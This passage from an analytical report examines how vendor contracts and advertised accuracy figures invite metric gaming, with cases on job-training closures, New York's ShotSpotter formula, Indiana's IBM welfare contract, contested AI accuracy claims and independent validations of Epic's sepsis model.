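Unlike any of these cases, an older American programme combines a contracted threshold, a documented change in conduct and an outside measure of the harm. Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, the federal government funded local agencies to train poor and unemployed people. States paid an agency a bonus if its figures, such as the share of trainees in work, reached set standards.

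The agencies had some control over when the state measured those figures. An agency recorded whether a trainee had a job on the day it formally closed the case, which could be up to 90 days after the training ended. Suppose the standard is 65% and 100 of an agency's trainees have finished by the end of the accounting year in June, 62 of whom have jobs. If the agency closes every case, it fails with 62%. If it waits until July to close the cases of ten unemployed trainees, it reports 62 out of 90, or 69%, and passes. An agency with 75 out of 100 in work might do the opposite. It could close the cases of ten more unemployed trainees early, still pass with 68%, and have fewer failures to count the next year.

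Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke's *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004) documents this kind of timing in the agencies' records. Agencies tended to close a case promptly if the trainee had a job and to wait if not, and their behaviour at the end of the year fitted the incentive to reach the standard. Courty and Marschke estimated that the gaming also reduced the benefit of the training itself, which suggests that it took staff time and money away from trainees. Waiting could have been harmless if it had only moved a failure from one year's report to the next.

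This evidence is stronger than any on AI vendors because the researchers knew the payment rule, could see when agencies closed each case, and could measure trainees' later earnings separately from the figures that earned the bonus. An AI vendor that decides when a case is closed could also time closures to improve its results. A buyer can prevent this by setting the measurement date in advance, for example by counting every conversation seven days after it began, whether or not the vendor considers it finished.

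## Audits and legal cases: gunshot detection, welfare processing and advertised error rates

Auditors and courts can demand records that researchers rarely see. New York City's auditors examined a contract that ties an AI vendor's pay to a percentage. They published the formula for the percentage, some of the monthly counts used to calculate it, and the penalty for missing the target.

### New York's contract for gunshot detection

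ShotSpotter is a network of outdoor microphones used to detect gunfire. The company that runs it, called SoundThinking since 2023, has more than 2,000 sensors in New York. When sensors pick up a bang that could be a shot, software locates and classifies it, and a company employee has about a minute to confirm or change the classification. Reviewers dismiss most sounds. If a reviewer classifies a sound as gunfire, the police receive an alert and send officers. The system's trade-off between missed gunfire and false alerts therefore depends on both the software and the reviewers' judgement.

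The New York Police Department (NYPD) first bought the system in 2014 and had paid $45.4 million for it by mid-2023. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report* (2024) on the contract, a renewal in 2021 added a service level agreement. The company promised to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire in the covered areas, leaving out silenced and very small-calibre weapons, and to locate it to within 25 metres. The target took effect in March 2022, with a monthly score for each borough:

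performance rate = published alerts / (published alerts + missed incidents + false negatives).

A published alert is any alert the company sends to the police. A missed incident is a confirmed shooting that the sensors didn't detect. A false negative, defined more narrowly than usual, is a shooting that the sensors detected but the software or a reviewer dismissed. In this form, the formula doesn't test the promised 25 metres.

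If a borough's score falls below 90% in at least two months of a quarter, the company owes a service credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees. The three-year renewal added $22 million to the contract, so two weeks' fees for the whole city come to about $280,000. If a borough qualified for the credit every quarter, the credits would total eight weeks' fees, or about 15% of its yearly cost.

### How a false alarm raises the score

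The formula has no term for false positives. A false alarm counts as a published alert, so it adds one to both the numerator and the denominator and raises the score. A borough reaches 90% when it has nine published alerts for every known miss, whether or not those alerts were for real gunfire. A system that sent an alert for every bang it detected would score close to 100%. The vendor therefore gains by raising more alerts, whereas the vendor in the hypothetical hospital contract gained by raising fewer.

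Manhattan was the only borough to miss the target in 2022. The table counts both missed incidents and false negatives as known misses. The last column shows how many more alerts, real or false, would have brought the score to 90%.

| Month in 2022 | Alerts | Known misses | Score | Further alerts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 149 | 21 | 88% | 40 |
| May | 145 | 12 | 92% | 0 |
| June | 133 | 21 | 86% | 56 |
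| July | 95 | 18 | 84% | 67 |
| August | 153 | 17 | 90% | 0 |
| September | 146 | 19 | 88% | 25 |

In June, the system would have met the contractual target with 56 more false alarms, or by catching six of the 21 shootings it missed. A real detection therefore raises the score far more than a false alarm does. But detecting more shootings may require better sensors, while a more lenient reviewer is enough to produce extra false alarms.

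The company owed credits for both quarters, and the auditors confirmed that the city deducted them. With 40 more alerts in April and 25 more in September, the company would have owed no credits for either quarter, because each would have had only one failing month. Officers spent an average of 32 minutes on each unconfirmed alert in June 2023, so 65 false alarms would have taken about 35 hours of police time, or twice that if officers went in pairs.

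The formula also counts a miss only if the police learn of the shooting in some other way, usually from a 911 call or a patrol. In its first reply to the audit, SoundThinking said that more than 80% of gunshots go unreported. If that were true of the shootings ShotSpotter missed, the 21 known misses in June 2022 would imply about 105 in total, and the score would drop from 86% to 56% even if every alert were real.

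That reporting figure is unreliable, though, because it comes from a Brookings Institution study that used ShotSpotter's own alerts to measure gunfire. False alarms would make people seem less likely to call 911 than they are. The Comptroller's auditors found that nobody had called 911 about 27% of the confirmed shootings in June 2023. The true share may be higher, since a 911 call is one way to confirm a shooting.

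### Thirteen percent or ninety-five

Auditors for the Comptroller, the city's elected financial officer, checked what share of alerts led police to a shooting. The police treat an alert as confirmed if they find evidence such as shell casings, a victim, a witness or video. By that standard, 20% of alerts were confirmed shootings in July 2022 and 17% in September. In the first six months of 2023, the monthly share was between 8% and 13%, although the contractual score was above 90% in all five boroughs.

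In June 2023 the police responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings and judged 47 to be unfounded, for example because the noise came from firecrackers. The other 771 remained unconfirmed, and the system's precision depends almost entirely on how one treats them:

| Treatment of the 771 unconfirmed alerts | Calculation | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None was gunfire | 122 / 940 | 13% |
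| Leave them out | 122 / 169 | 72% |
| All were gunfire | 893 / 940 | 95% |

Both extremes are hard to believe. Officers arrived on average about four and a half minutes after the sound, so a shooter could have already left with the casings. A bullet fired into the air may leave nothing to find. But some of the 771 were surely other noises. Brooklyn Defender Services, a public defender group that wants the city to drop ShotSpotter, obtained police records of 75,266 alerts from March 2015 to August 2024. Alerts rose by 200% to 250% around the Fourth of July and the share that police confirmed fell, as one would expect if the system were mistaking fireworks for gunfire. The group's report also cites an analysis of Boston's alerts by the ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group, which found that 16% matched fireworks, backfiring vehicles and other common city sounds.

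The city could narrow the range without waiting for better police evidence. Independent acoustic experts could listen to a random 200 of the 771 recordings, without knowing what the officers had found, and estimate precision to within about five percentage points. The experts' own mistakes would add further error, since a firecracker and a pistol can sound alike on a recording.

Both sides have tended to cite the end of the range that suits them. When the Comptroller, Brad Lander, criticised the contract in 2025, he said "false positives" sent police out to "car backfires and other loud noises" nearly 87% of the time, a figure that includes every unconfirmed alert. SoundThinking said it was erroneous and dangerous to assume that an unconfirmed alert is false, and the company is right on this narrow point.

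### How the police and the company answered

The police opposed postponing renewal until the city had evaluated the system more thoroughly. They argued that later investigation may confirm a shooting that the first officers at the scene couldn't, although they don't collect data on how often this happens. They also said they were open to a better performance standard but that the auditors had never proposed one. This complaint is fair, because a formula that subtracted points for false alarms would need a reliable way to identify them, which New York doesn't have.

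The police may also want a low threshold for alerts. In June 2023 officers reached the scene of a ShotSpotter alert 1 minute 38 seconds faster than they reached outdoor gunfire reported to 911, and nobody called 911 about 33 of that month's confirmed shootings. The police say the alerts save more time than this, because callers hesitate before phoning. However, the auditors estimated that officers spent 427 hours that month on alerts they couldn't confirm. A police chief could reasonably accept several wasted trips for each shooting victim found sooner, but the contract doesn't set an acceptable number or charge the vendor for wasted trips.

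In a formal letter, SoundThinking (2024) described New York's 90% requirement as stricter than any other customer's. The company's earlier *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024) rejects as "Absolutely false" a police reform group's claim that it is not contractually liable for false alerts. That denial could be true of its contracts with other cities, but the New York formula does not penalize false alerts.

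The company's main evidence of accuracy is a report it commissioned. Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) covers about 672,000 alerts across all customers from 2019 to 2021. It gives an accuracy of 97.69% and a false positive rate of 0.36%, or roughly 2,400 false alarms in three years.

Edgeworth counted an error only if a police force had reported it to the company and the company had agreed. Under this rule, all 771 of New York's unconfirmed alerts would count as correct unless the police had reported them to the company, much as Intercom's billing counts customers who don't reply as satisfied. Even the 47 alerts that police called unfounded made up 5% of that month's total, about 14 times Edgeworth's error rate, though the periods and customers differ.

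Edgeworth tested for under-reporting by removing the customers that reported potential errors least often, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. This test would reveal under-reporting by a few careless police forces, but if nearly all forces seldom report false alarms, removing the worst reporters changes very little. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) argue that the company's methods for reporting such figures lack a reasonable level of scientific rigour. The company chose and paid Edgeworth, just as the factories in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors, but the counting rule is a larger weakness because it would produce a high figure even if the auditor were completely honest.

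### Did the company lower its bar?

The Comptroller's office later said the contract gave the company "a significant incentive to over-report". The audit supports that claim but didn't examine whether the company had acted on the incentive.

Between the two sampled months of 2022 and the first half of 2023, the contractual score improved while the share of confirmed alerts dropped. July 2022 had the lowest contractual score of its fiscal year but the highest share of confirmed alerts in the eight sampled months. This pattern could arise if the company lowered its threshold for issuing alerts after a bad summer, or if gun crime fell. Shootings in New York did fall by about a quarter in 2023. If there are fewer gunshots but as many other loud bangs, a smaller share of alerts will be real even if the threshold stays the same. July also isn't a typical month, because the auditors picked it for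 its low score.

Manhattan's monthly counts suggest that reviewers did not become more lenient. If they had, they should have wrongly dismissed fewer shootings, but the number of shootings that ShotSpotter detected but dismissed rose from 24 in the first half of 2022 to 33 in the second. The number its sensors never detected fell from 95 to 61, which fits the company's statement that it had moved and replaced sensors in Harlem, where noise and dense buildings interfered with detection. The numbers are small, and fewer shootings would also mean fewer misses, but the counts fit better hardware more closely than more lenient reviewing.

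The timing of the penalties also suggests that the company wasn't gaming the score. In both the second and third quarters of 2022, Manhattan missed the target in the first month and met it in the second, so the third month decided whether the company owed a credit. A company determined to game the score would have issued alerts most freely in those third months, June and September, but Manhattan missed the target in both. August's score was exactly 90%, and one alert fewer would have meant failure, but a single close result in a year isn't remarkable.

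The longer record also gives little support to the suspicion. Brooklyn Defender Services found that police had confirmed 16.57% of alerts since 2015, and it described the rate as remarkably stable, even though the target was introduced only in 2022. However, the group was arguing that the system had always performed badly, so it wasn't looking for a change in the company's behaviour. The Associated Press obtained instructions that set a strict standard for reviewers, including "100% certainty of gunfire in reviewer's mind", but they don't show how reviewers apply that standard in under a minute.

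So the company probably didn't lower its threshold for reporting a sound as gunfire in Manhattan in 2022, and the public figures aren't enough to determine what happened in 2023. SoundThinking could resolve this by releasing monthly counts of the sounds it dismissed in each borough, along with any changes to its software and instructions. If it began dismissing a smaller share of sounds in Manhattan after March 2022, but not in boroughs that were comfortably meeting the target, that would be strong evidence of Goodharting.

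### The contract since 2025

On 5 February 2025 the New York City Comptroller refused to register the renewal of the ShotSpotter contract. According to the office's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), the reasons were procedural: the renewal added an option for an extra year that the city's rules don't allow, and the police had signed it without the necessary legal approvals. The audit played no part in the decision, because the Comptroller may judge only whether a contract followed the rules.

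SoundThinking replied that the police had asked for the extra year. It said the claim that the contract lacked performance standards and penalties was "wholly incorrect", and that the proposed renewal kept both. The reply did not address Lander's narrower complaint that nothing in the contract penalises false positives.

Thirteen days after the refusal, SoundThinking (2025) announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million. The police updated their ShotSpotter policy in February 2026. No public information suggests that the new agreement counts false alarms.

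A New York City law passed in 2026 will require the police to publish incidents in which someone fires a gun but hits nobody, according to Parascandola's *NYPD to Publicly Report Gunfire Incidents Without Victims* (2026). This may soon give outside researchers better data to compare with ShotSpotter's alerts, though the data would still omit any gunfire that left no evidence.

### Indiana's welfare contract with IBM

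The ShotSpotter audit documents an incentive but does not show that the vendor acted on it. The state of Indiana accused its vendor's side of gaming a deadline, and the dispute went to court.

In December 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year contract, worth about $1.3 billion, for IBM to modernise how the state processed applications for food stamps, Medicaid and cash assistance. Call centres, online forms and scanned documents replaced much of the work of local caseworkers. The project involved automation and outsourcing but little that anyone would now call AI. But under the contract, the state judged IBM by performance indicators, including several for whether it processed applications on time.

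The state alleged that workers closed cases prematurely to meet the deadlines. Food stamp applications normally need a decision within 30 days. Suppose 100 applications reach their deadline and staff have properly finished 80. The on-time rate is 80% if staff leave the other 20 open, but 100% if they reject them for missing documents. An applicant who applies again starts a new 30-day clock. The job-training agencies that chose when to close a case could raise their results in a similar way.

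Virginia Eubanks reports in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that Indiana denied more than a million applications in the first three years of the project, 54% more than in the three years before. The increase is an independent sign of harm, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the deadlines. A recession began during those years and brought in more applicants. State employees also still made the final eligibility decisions, so IBM's side couldn't have produced the denials alone.

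Indiana cancelled the contract in 2009, and each side sued the other. After a trial in 2012, Judge David Dreyer wrote that "neither party deserves to win this case". He found that IBM's failures were not a material breach, one serious enough to justify cancellation, because the state had also received substantial benefits. He awarded IBM about $52 million plus interest.

In 2016 the Indiana Supreme Court reversed the finding that IBM had not materially breached the contract. It held that when a contract sets its own standard for a material breach, judges must apply that standard. IBM's failures, taken together, met it. IBM kept about $49.5 million in fees for equipment and for subcontracts the state had taken over. A second trial judge then set the state's damages at $128 million, which left IBM owing about $78 million. The Supreme Court upheld that result in 2019.

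The courts could reach these rulings from IBM's missed targets, without deciding why workers had closed particular cases. Even if workers closed cases to meet deadlines, IBM still missed its targets. The 2016 ruling also means that the choice of indicators can strongly affect whether a court finds a vendor in breach. A vendor that met every deadline by wrongly rejecting applicants would have been harder to hold in breach than one that handled applications properly but late, unless the contract also measured wrong decisions.

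### An advertised hallucination rate

Regulators have also challenged accuracy figures that AI companies used in advertising. These cases show that a precise percentage may have little evidence to support it. They concern claims made to potential customers, so they do not show how a vendor responds to a contracted threshold.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that uses generative AI to summarise patients' records for doctors and nurses. At least four large Texas hospitals used it. Statements that a model makes up are called hallucinations. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000 and a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001%, which is the same rate.

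Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton alleged that these figures were likely inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024 without paying a penalty. If Pieces advertises such a figure during the settlement's five-year term, it must explain what the measure means and how it calculated the result.

A rate that low is very hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that severe errors occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find none. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. A company could reach the same figure with much less work by defining "severe" narrowly or by counting only the errors that busy doctors happened to report. A hospital that wanted the number in its contract would need to settle how severe errors are defined and counted before signing.

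### A detector that was 98% accurate

Workado advertised its tool for estimating whether a person or an AI wrote a text as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that independent testing had found it only 53% accurate on general-purpose writing. Random guessing would be 50% accurate on an even mix of human and AI texts.

According to the FTC, Workado told customers that it had developed the model with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, when the model had been trained or fine-tuned to work well only on academic writing. This is an extreme form of the problem of an acceptance test with the wrong mix of cases. The FTC's final order, from August 2025, imposed no fine but bars Workado from making claims about its detectors' effectiveness without reliable evidence.

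The facts behind the order suggest that a contract should specify the kind of text used in the acceptance test. A publisher that had copied the 98% figure into an agreement without doing so might have let Workado pass the test on academic papers, and then used the tool to judge blog posts.

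## Independent hospital studies of purchased clinical models

Hospitals can check an advertised accuracy figure better than most buyers can, because their own records eventually show which patients were ill. Several have tested the prediction models they use and published the results. These studies are the best evidence of how well vendors' advertised metrics match performance in use, although hardly any mention a contract.

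### How hospitals get prediction models

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey in which 65% of hospitals said they used predictive models. Of those that did, 79% had models from the company that supplied their electronic health record. Only 61% of these users had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to test, so poorer hospitals probably rely more on the supplier's figures.

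Those figures usually include an AUC, which measures how well the model ranks ill patients above healthy ones. For a model that produces a new score every 15 minutes, someone first has to decide which of a patient's scores to count and when the illness began. These choices can change the AUC a great deal.

Regulators don't necessarily review the clinical models that hospitals buy. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, Epic's sepsis tool, the most widely studied of these models, didn't have to pass a Food and Drug Administration review before hospitals used it, and no formal system monitors its performance across sites.

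### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. It contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals, and early antibiotics and fluids save lives. Epic Systems released a model to predict sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had 42% of the American acute-care market for health records in 2024. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet.

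Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used proprietary sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). With alerts at a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 6,971 stays and detected 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. Its precision was 12%, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Its accuracy was about 80%, while a system that never raised an alert would have scored 93%.

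Doctors had already recognised sepsis in many of the patients the model correctly flagged. Only 183 of the septic patients it flagged hadn't received antibiotics in time, so it flagged 38 hospital stays for each patient it might have helped.

Epic disputed the study. In a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had used a hypothetical setup with a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients. A higher threshold would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

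The objection about the threshold is only partly convincing. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of the septic patients and would then miss more. The AUC would stay the same. The threshold tested, 6, was also the one a committee at the Michigan hospital had chosen, and it was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested.

Epic's better argument is that hospitals using the model have reported benefits. The company told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, that customers had cut the odds of dying from sepsis by 44% and given antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. The mortality figure comes from a before-and-after comparison that identified sepsis from billing codes. If the alerts made staff more aware of sepsis, staff may have recorded more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if no more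 patients survived. The antibiotic result is stronger because it comes from a randomised trial in one emergency department, where the alerts went to pharmacists as well as doctors. A model with a mediocre AUC can apparently still be useful if a hospital organises its response to the alerts well.

### Alerts that come after the doctor has acted

A sepsis alert is most useful if it arrives before anyone suspects sepsis. The invented timeline below follows patient A, who develops sepsis, and patient B, who doesn't. The model raises an alert at a score of 6.

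| Time | What happens to patient A | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | Has a slight fever | 3 | 5 |
| 10:00 | A doctor suspects sepsis and orders blood cultures and antibiotics | 4 | 5 |
| 10:15 | The model registers the orders | 12 | 4 |
| 13:00 | Meets the formal definition of sepsis | 25 | 4 |
| 18:00 | Moves to intensive care | 60 | 3 |

Researchers usually compare each patient's highest score. If they count only the scores up to when the doctor ordered treatment, B's highest is 5 and A's is 4, so the model ranks the pair wrongly. If they count later scores too, A's highest rises to 12 by 13:00 and to 60 over the whole stay, while B's remains 5, so the model ranks the pair correctly. The AUC averages such comparisons over all pairs of patients, so counting later scores raises it. The later scores don't help patient A, because the first alert comes 15 minutes after the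 doctor ordered treatment.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital. The study treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis) as the moment staff began to act. In 85% of sepsis cases, that moment came before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis.

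| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before staff had begun to act | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Under the strictest rule, the model's precision was 5%, about the same as the share of all patients who developed sepsis. The patients it flagged were therefore about as likely to develop sepsis as patients picked at random.

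Part of the drop occurs because early prediction is harder and the model has less data. To estimate that part, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. As a rough guide, over half of the drop in Epic's model came from the harder task, and the rest came from its reliance on inputs that reflected what staff had already done, including antibiotics.

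*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reported the same weakness in two county emergency departments, where the original model detected 14.7% of sepsis cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

If a vendor were paid for a high whole-stay AUC, it could easily raise the score by using doctors' orders as model inputs. Nothing suggests that Epic had this motive. Any model trained on data from after treatment begins will tend to rely on doctors' orders, because an order is a strong sign that a patient is ill.

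### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, predicts sepsis as defined by the standard Sepsis-3 criteria, and lets hospitals retrain it on their own patients' data. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

The new version of Epic's sepsis model is clearly better than the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained the model. The new version's AUC was 0.82 at Michigan and 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92 at the others, while the original's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version.

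Two further studies ran the new model silently, without showing its scores to doctors. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a retrained version at nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham group. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the standard version at three hospitals around Boston. All three teams also tried a stricter way of counting:

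| Study | AUC, usual method | Stricter method | AUC, stricter method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 0.82 to 0.92 | Only scores before staff began to act | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| Dutta and colleagues | 0.89 | Only scores before the first lactate order | 0.75 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 0.86 | Every score, judged on the next eight hours | 0.62 |

The new model seems to depend much less on doctors' orders than the old one did. When Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before blood cultures or antibiotics, the AUC didn't fall with the Sepsis-3 definition, and it fell slightly with one of the two other definitions they tested. They concluded that early predictions were not significantly worse, but their result for lactate orders doesn't fit well with this.

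Tuttle and colleagues were concerned that the usual method takes one score per patient, although doctors receive alerts throughout a stay. For patients with sepsis, the team's version of this method used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which left out any earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis typically stayed 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with it, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm about them. When the researchers judged every score separately, the number of false alerts for each correct one rose from 6 to 24. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, a common way to reduce interruptions for staff, lowered the AUC to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm could block a useful alert later.

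A contract for the new model would also have to specify which patients count. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if a routine blood count isn't available yet. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore excluded patients who became septic in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If the model catches 60% of the remaining cases, it catches only 42% of the total. The exclusion is medically reasonable because there is almost nothing to predict for such patients, but a hospital that saw only the 60% figure would overestimate how many cases the model catches.

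A contract also could not copy another hospital's alert setting. To catch 60% of the counted cases, Michigan needed alerts at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed them at 37. At the settings that caught 60%, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients at the four health systems had sepsis.

### Why Epic's figure and the hospitals' figures differed

Different definitions of sepsis probably account for much of the 0.13 to 0.20 gap between Epic's AUC and Michigan's for the original model. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis doctors would recognise, and when. Singh adds that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used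 a definition that matters less to patients.

In Dutta and colleagues' study, the new model's AUC varied with the definition of sepsis, even with the same patients and scores. It was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the definition the US government uses to judge hospitals' sepsis care, and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. A vendor free to choose the definition could raise the reported AUC by up to 0.09 without changing the model.

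Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the original model did worse where patients were sicker, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other serious illnesses. The revised model also had its lowest AUC at the Michigan hospital, which takes many complex cases.

Drift, a gradual change in patients or medical practice after a model is built, is a weaker explanation because the data in the 2021 study ended in October 2019, only about a year after the model's release. Drift does happen. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that alerts from the original model jumped at 24 hospitals when the pandemic arrived, but that was after the 2021 study's data ended.

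There is some evidence of a wider pattern. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined 22 independent studies of Epic's prediction models. For three of the five models (sepsis, readmission and end-of-life care), the independent AUC fell below the range Epic had reported. If this were due only to chance differences between hospitals, some of the independent results should have been higher. Epic replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of the studies tested its first-generation models.

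Consistently flattering figures could come from Goodharting, from overfitting to the hospitals where Epic built the models, or from the use of convenient data such as billing codes. Establishing Goodharting would require evidence that Epic chose its definitions because they raised the score, and no such evidence is public. Epic has also said that it doesn't charge for the sepsis model, so missing an accuracy target may not have cost it anything. Epic also switched to a definition that outsiders could check more easily, which a company interested only in the score would have had little reason to do.

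### A cost label that stood in for illness

A model can be accurate and still predict the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial model that hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The hospitals wanted to find the sickest patients, but the model predicted the cost of each patient's care.

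The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. As a result, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score where the hospital enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. If the hospital had enrolled equally sick patients regardless of race, the share of enrolled patients who were Black would have risen from 18% to 47%.

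The model would have satisfied a contract for accurate cost predictions, and an insurer using it to plan a budget would have received what it paid for. Once the vendor learned of the bias, it confirmed the problem in national data on 3.7 million patients and worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. The vendor had apparently chosen a convenient label without noticing what it left out, rather than gaming a metric.

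### A good average with a bad subgroup

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) examined a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on later X-rays. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain, and 0.77 for those without one.

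As with the original sepsis model, much of this model's apparent skill came from recognising patients who were already being treated. Patients without a drain most need a diagnosis, but the average score does not show how poorly the model does on them. The researchers trained the model on a public set of X-rays, so the result shows a risk, not a defect in a product that hospitals had bought.

A purchased model's overall AUC can also be much higher than its AUC for some groups of patients. Tuttle and colleagues found that the revised sepsis model had an AUC of 0.86 overall but only 0.75 for patients over 69, who made up just over half of all sepsis cases. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.89 overall and 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. In about two-thirds of the visits in their data, the patient went home from the emergency department. Few of these patients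 had sepsis, and the model easily ranked them as low risk, which raised the overall AUC.

A buyer can ask for results by group if it knows which groups to ask for. Hospital records usually include age and type of admission, but someone had to look through the X-rays to find the ones that showed a drain.

### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a harmful model's AUC can rise after deployment, so checking the AUC again after a year of use is not a reliable safeguard.

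Suppose a hospital gives radiotherapy to 200 cancer patients, half with fast-growing tumours and half with slow-growing ones. A model learns from past records that 50% of the first group and 80% of the second survive for six months. The hospital then treats only patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 60%. But radiotherapy was helping the patients with fast-growing tumours, and without it only 20 of them survive for six months.

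| | Fast-growing: survive | Fast-growing: die | Slow-growing: survive | Slow-growing: die | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 50 | 50 | 80 | 20 | 0.66 |
| Hospital follows the model | 20 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 0.80 |

The model causes 30 more deaths, and its AUC rises from 0.66 to 0.80 because the two groups now differ more. A vendor whose contract requires an AUC of at least 0.75 would go from failing to passing.

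A calibration check would reveal the change at first, since the model still predicts 50% survival for a group in which only 20% survive. But if the vendor retrains the model on the new records, it will predict 20%, calibration will look good again, and the hospital will have even more reason to withhold treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, its use hasn't changed patients' outcomes, so perfectly stable calibration is a poor goal for a tool meant to improve care.

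These mathematical results don't show how often real hospitals cause such harm. The sepsis studies contain a milder version of the problem. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as septic only if staff order a culture and give antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to do both. Wong, Currey and colleagues warn that this could have inflated their accuracy figures, although recorded sepsis rates didn't change after the new model arrived. The silent tests avoid this problem because staff don't see the alerts.

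A model can also score badly because it helps patients. If an alert leads a doctor to treat an infection before any organ fails, the patient never meets the definition of sepsis, and the alert counts as a false alarm. A vendor paid for precision would then earn less. To find out whether a model helps, a hospital has to compare patients' health with and without it, ideally in a randomised trial.

### Payments for using a model

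Hospitals may have reasons besides accuracy to adopt a model. *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a 2021 report by the news site STAT that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its prediction models and making other technical upgrades. The payments came through Epic's Honor Roll programme, which began in 2017. Epic said that the programme was voluntary and that the early warning model it required for sepsis could come from another company or from the hospital itself.

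Unlike a service credit, which pays a hospital if a model performs badly, the Honor Roll paid it for switching a model on, so the hospital had less reason to run a test that might show the model should be switched off. The Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen pointed out that the payments also make adoption a weaker sign of quality, because a vendor that boasts about how many hospitals use its models may have paid some of them to do so.

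### How Ontario bought AI note-takers

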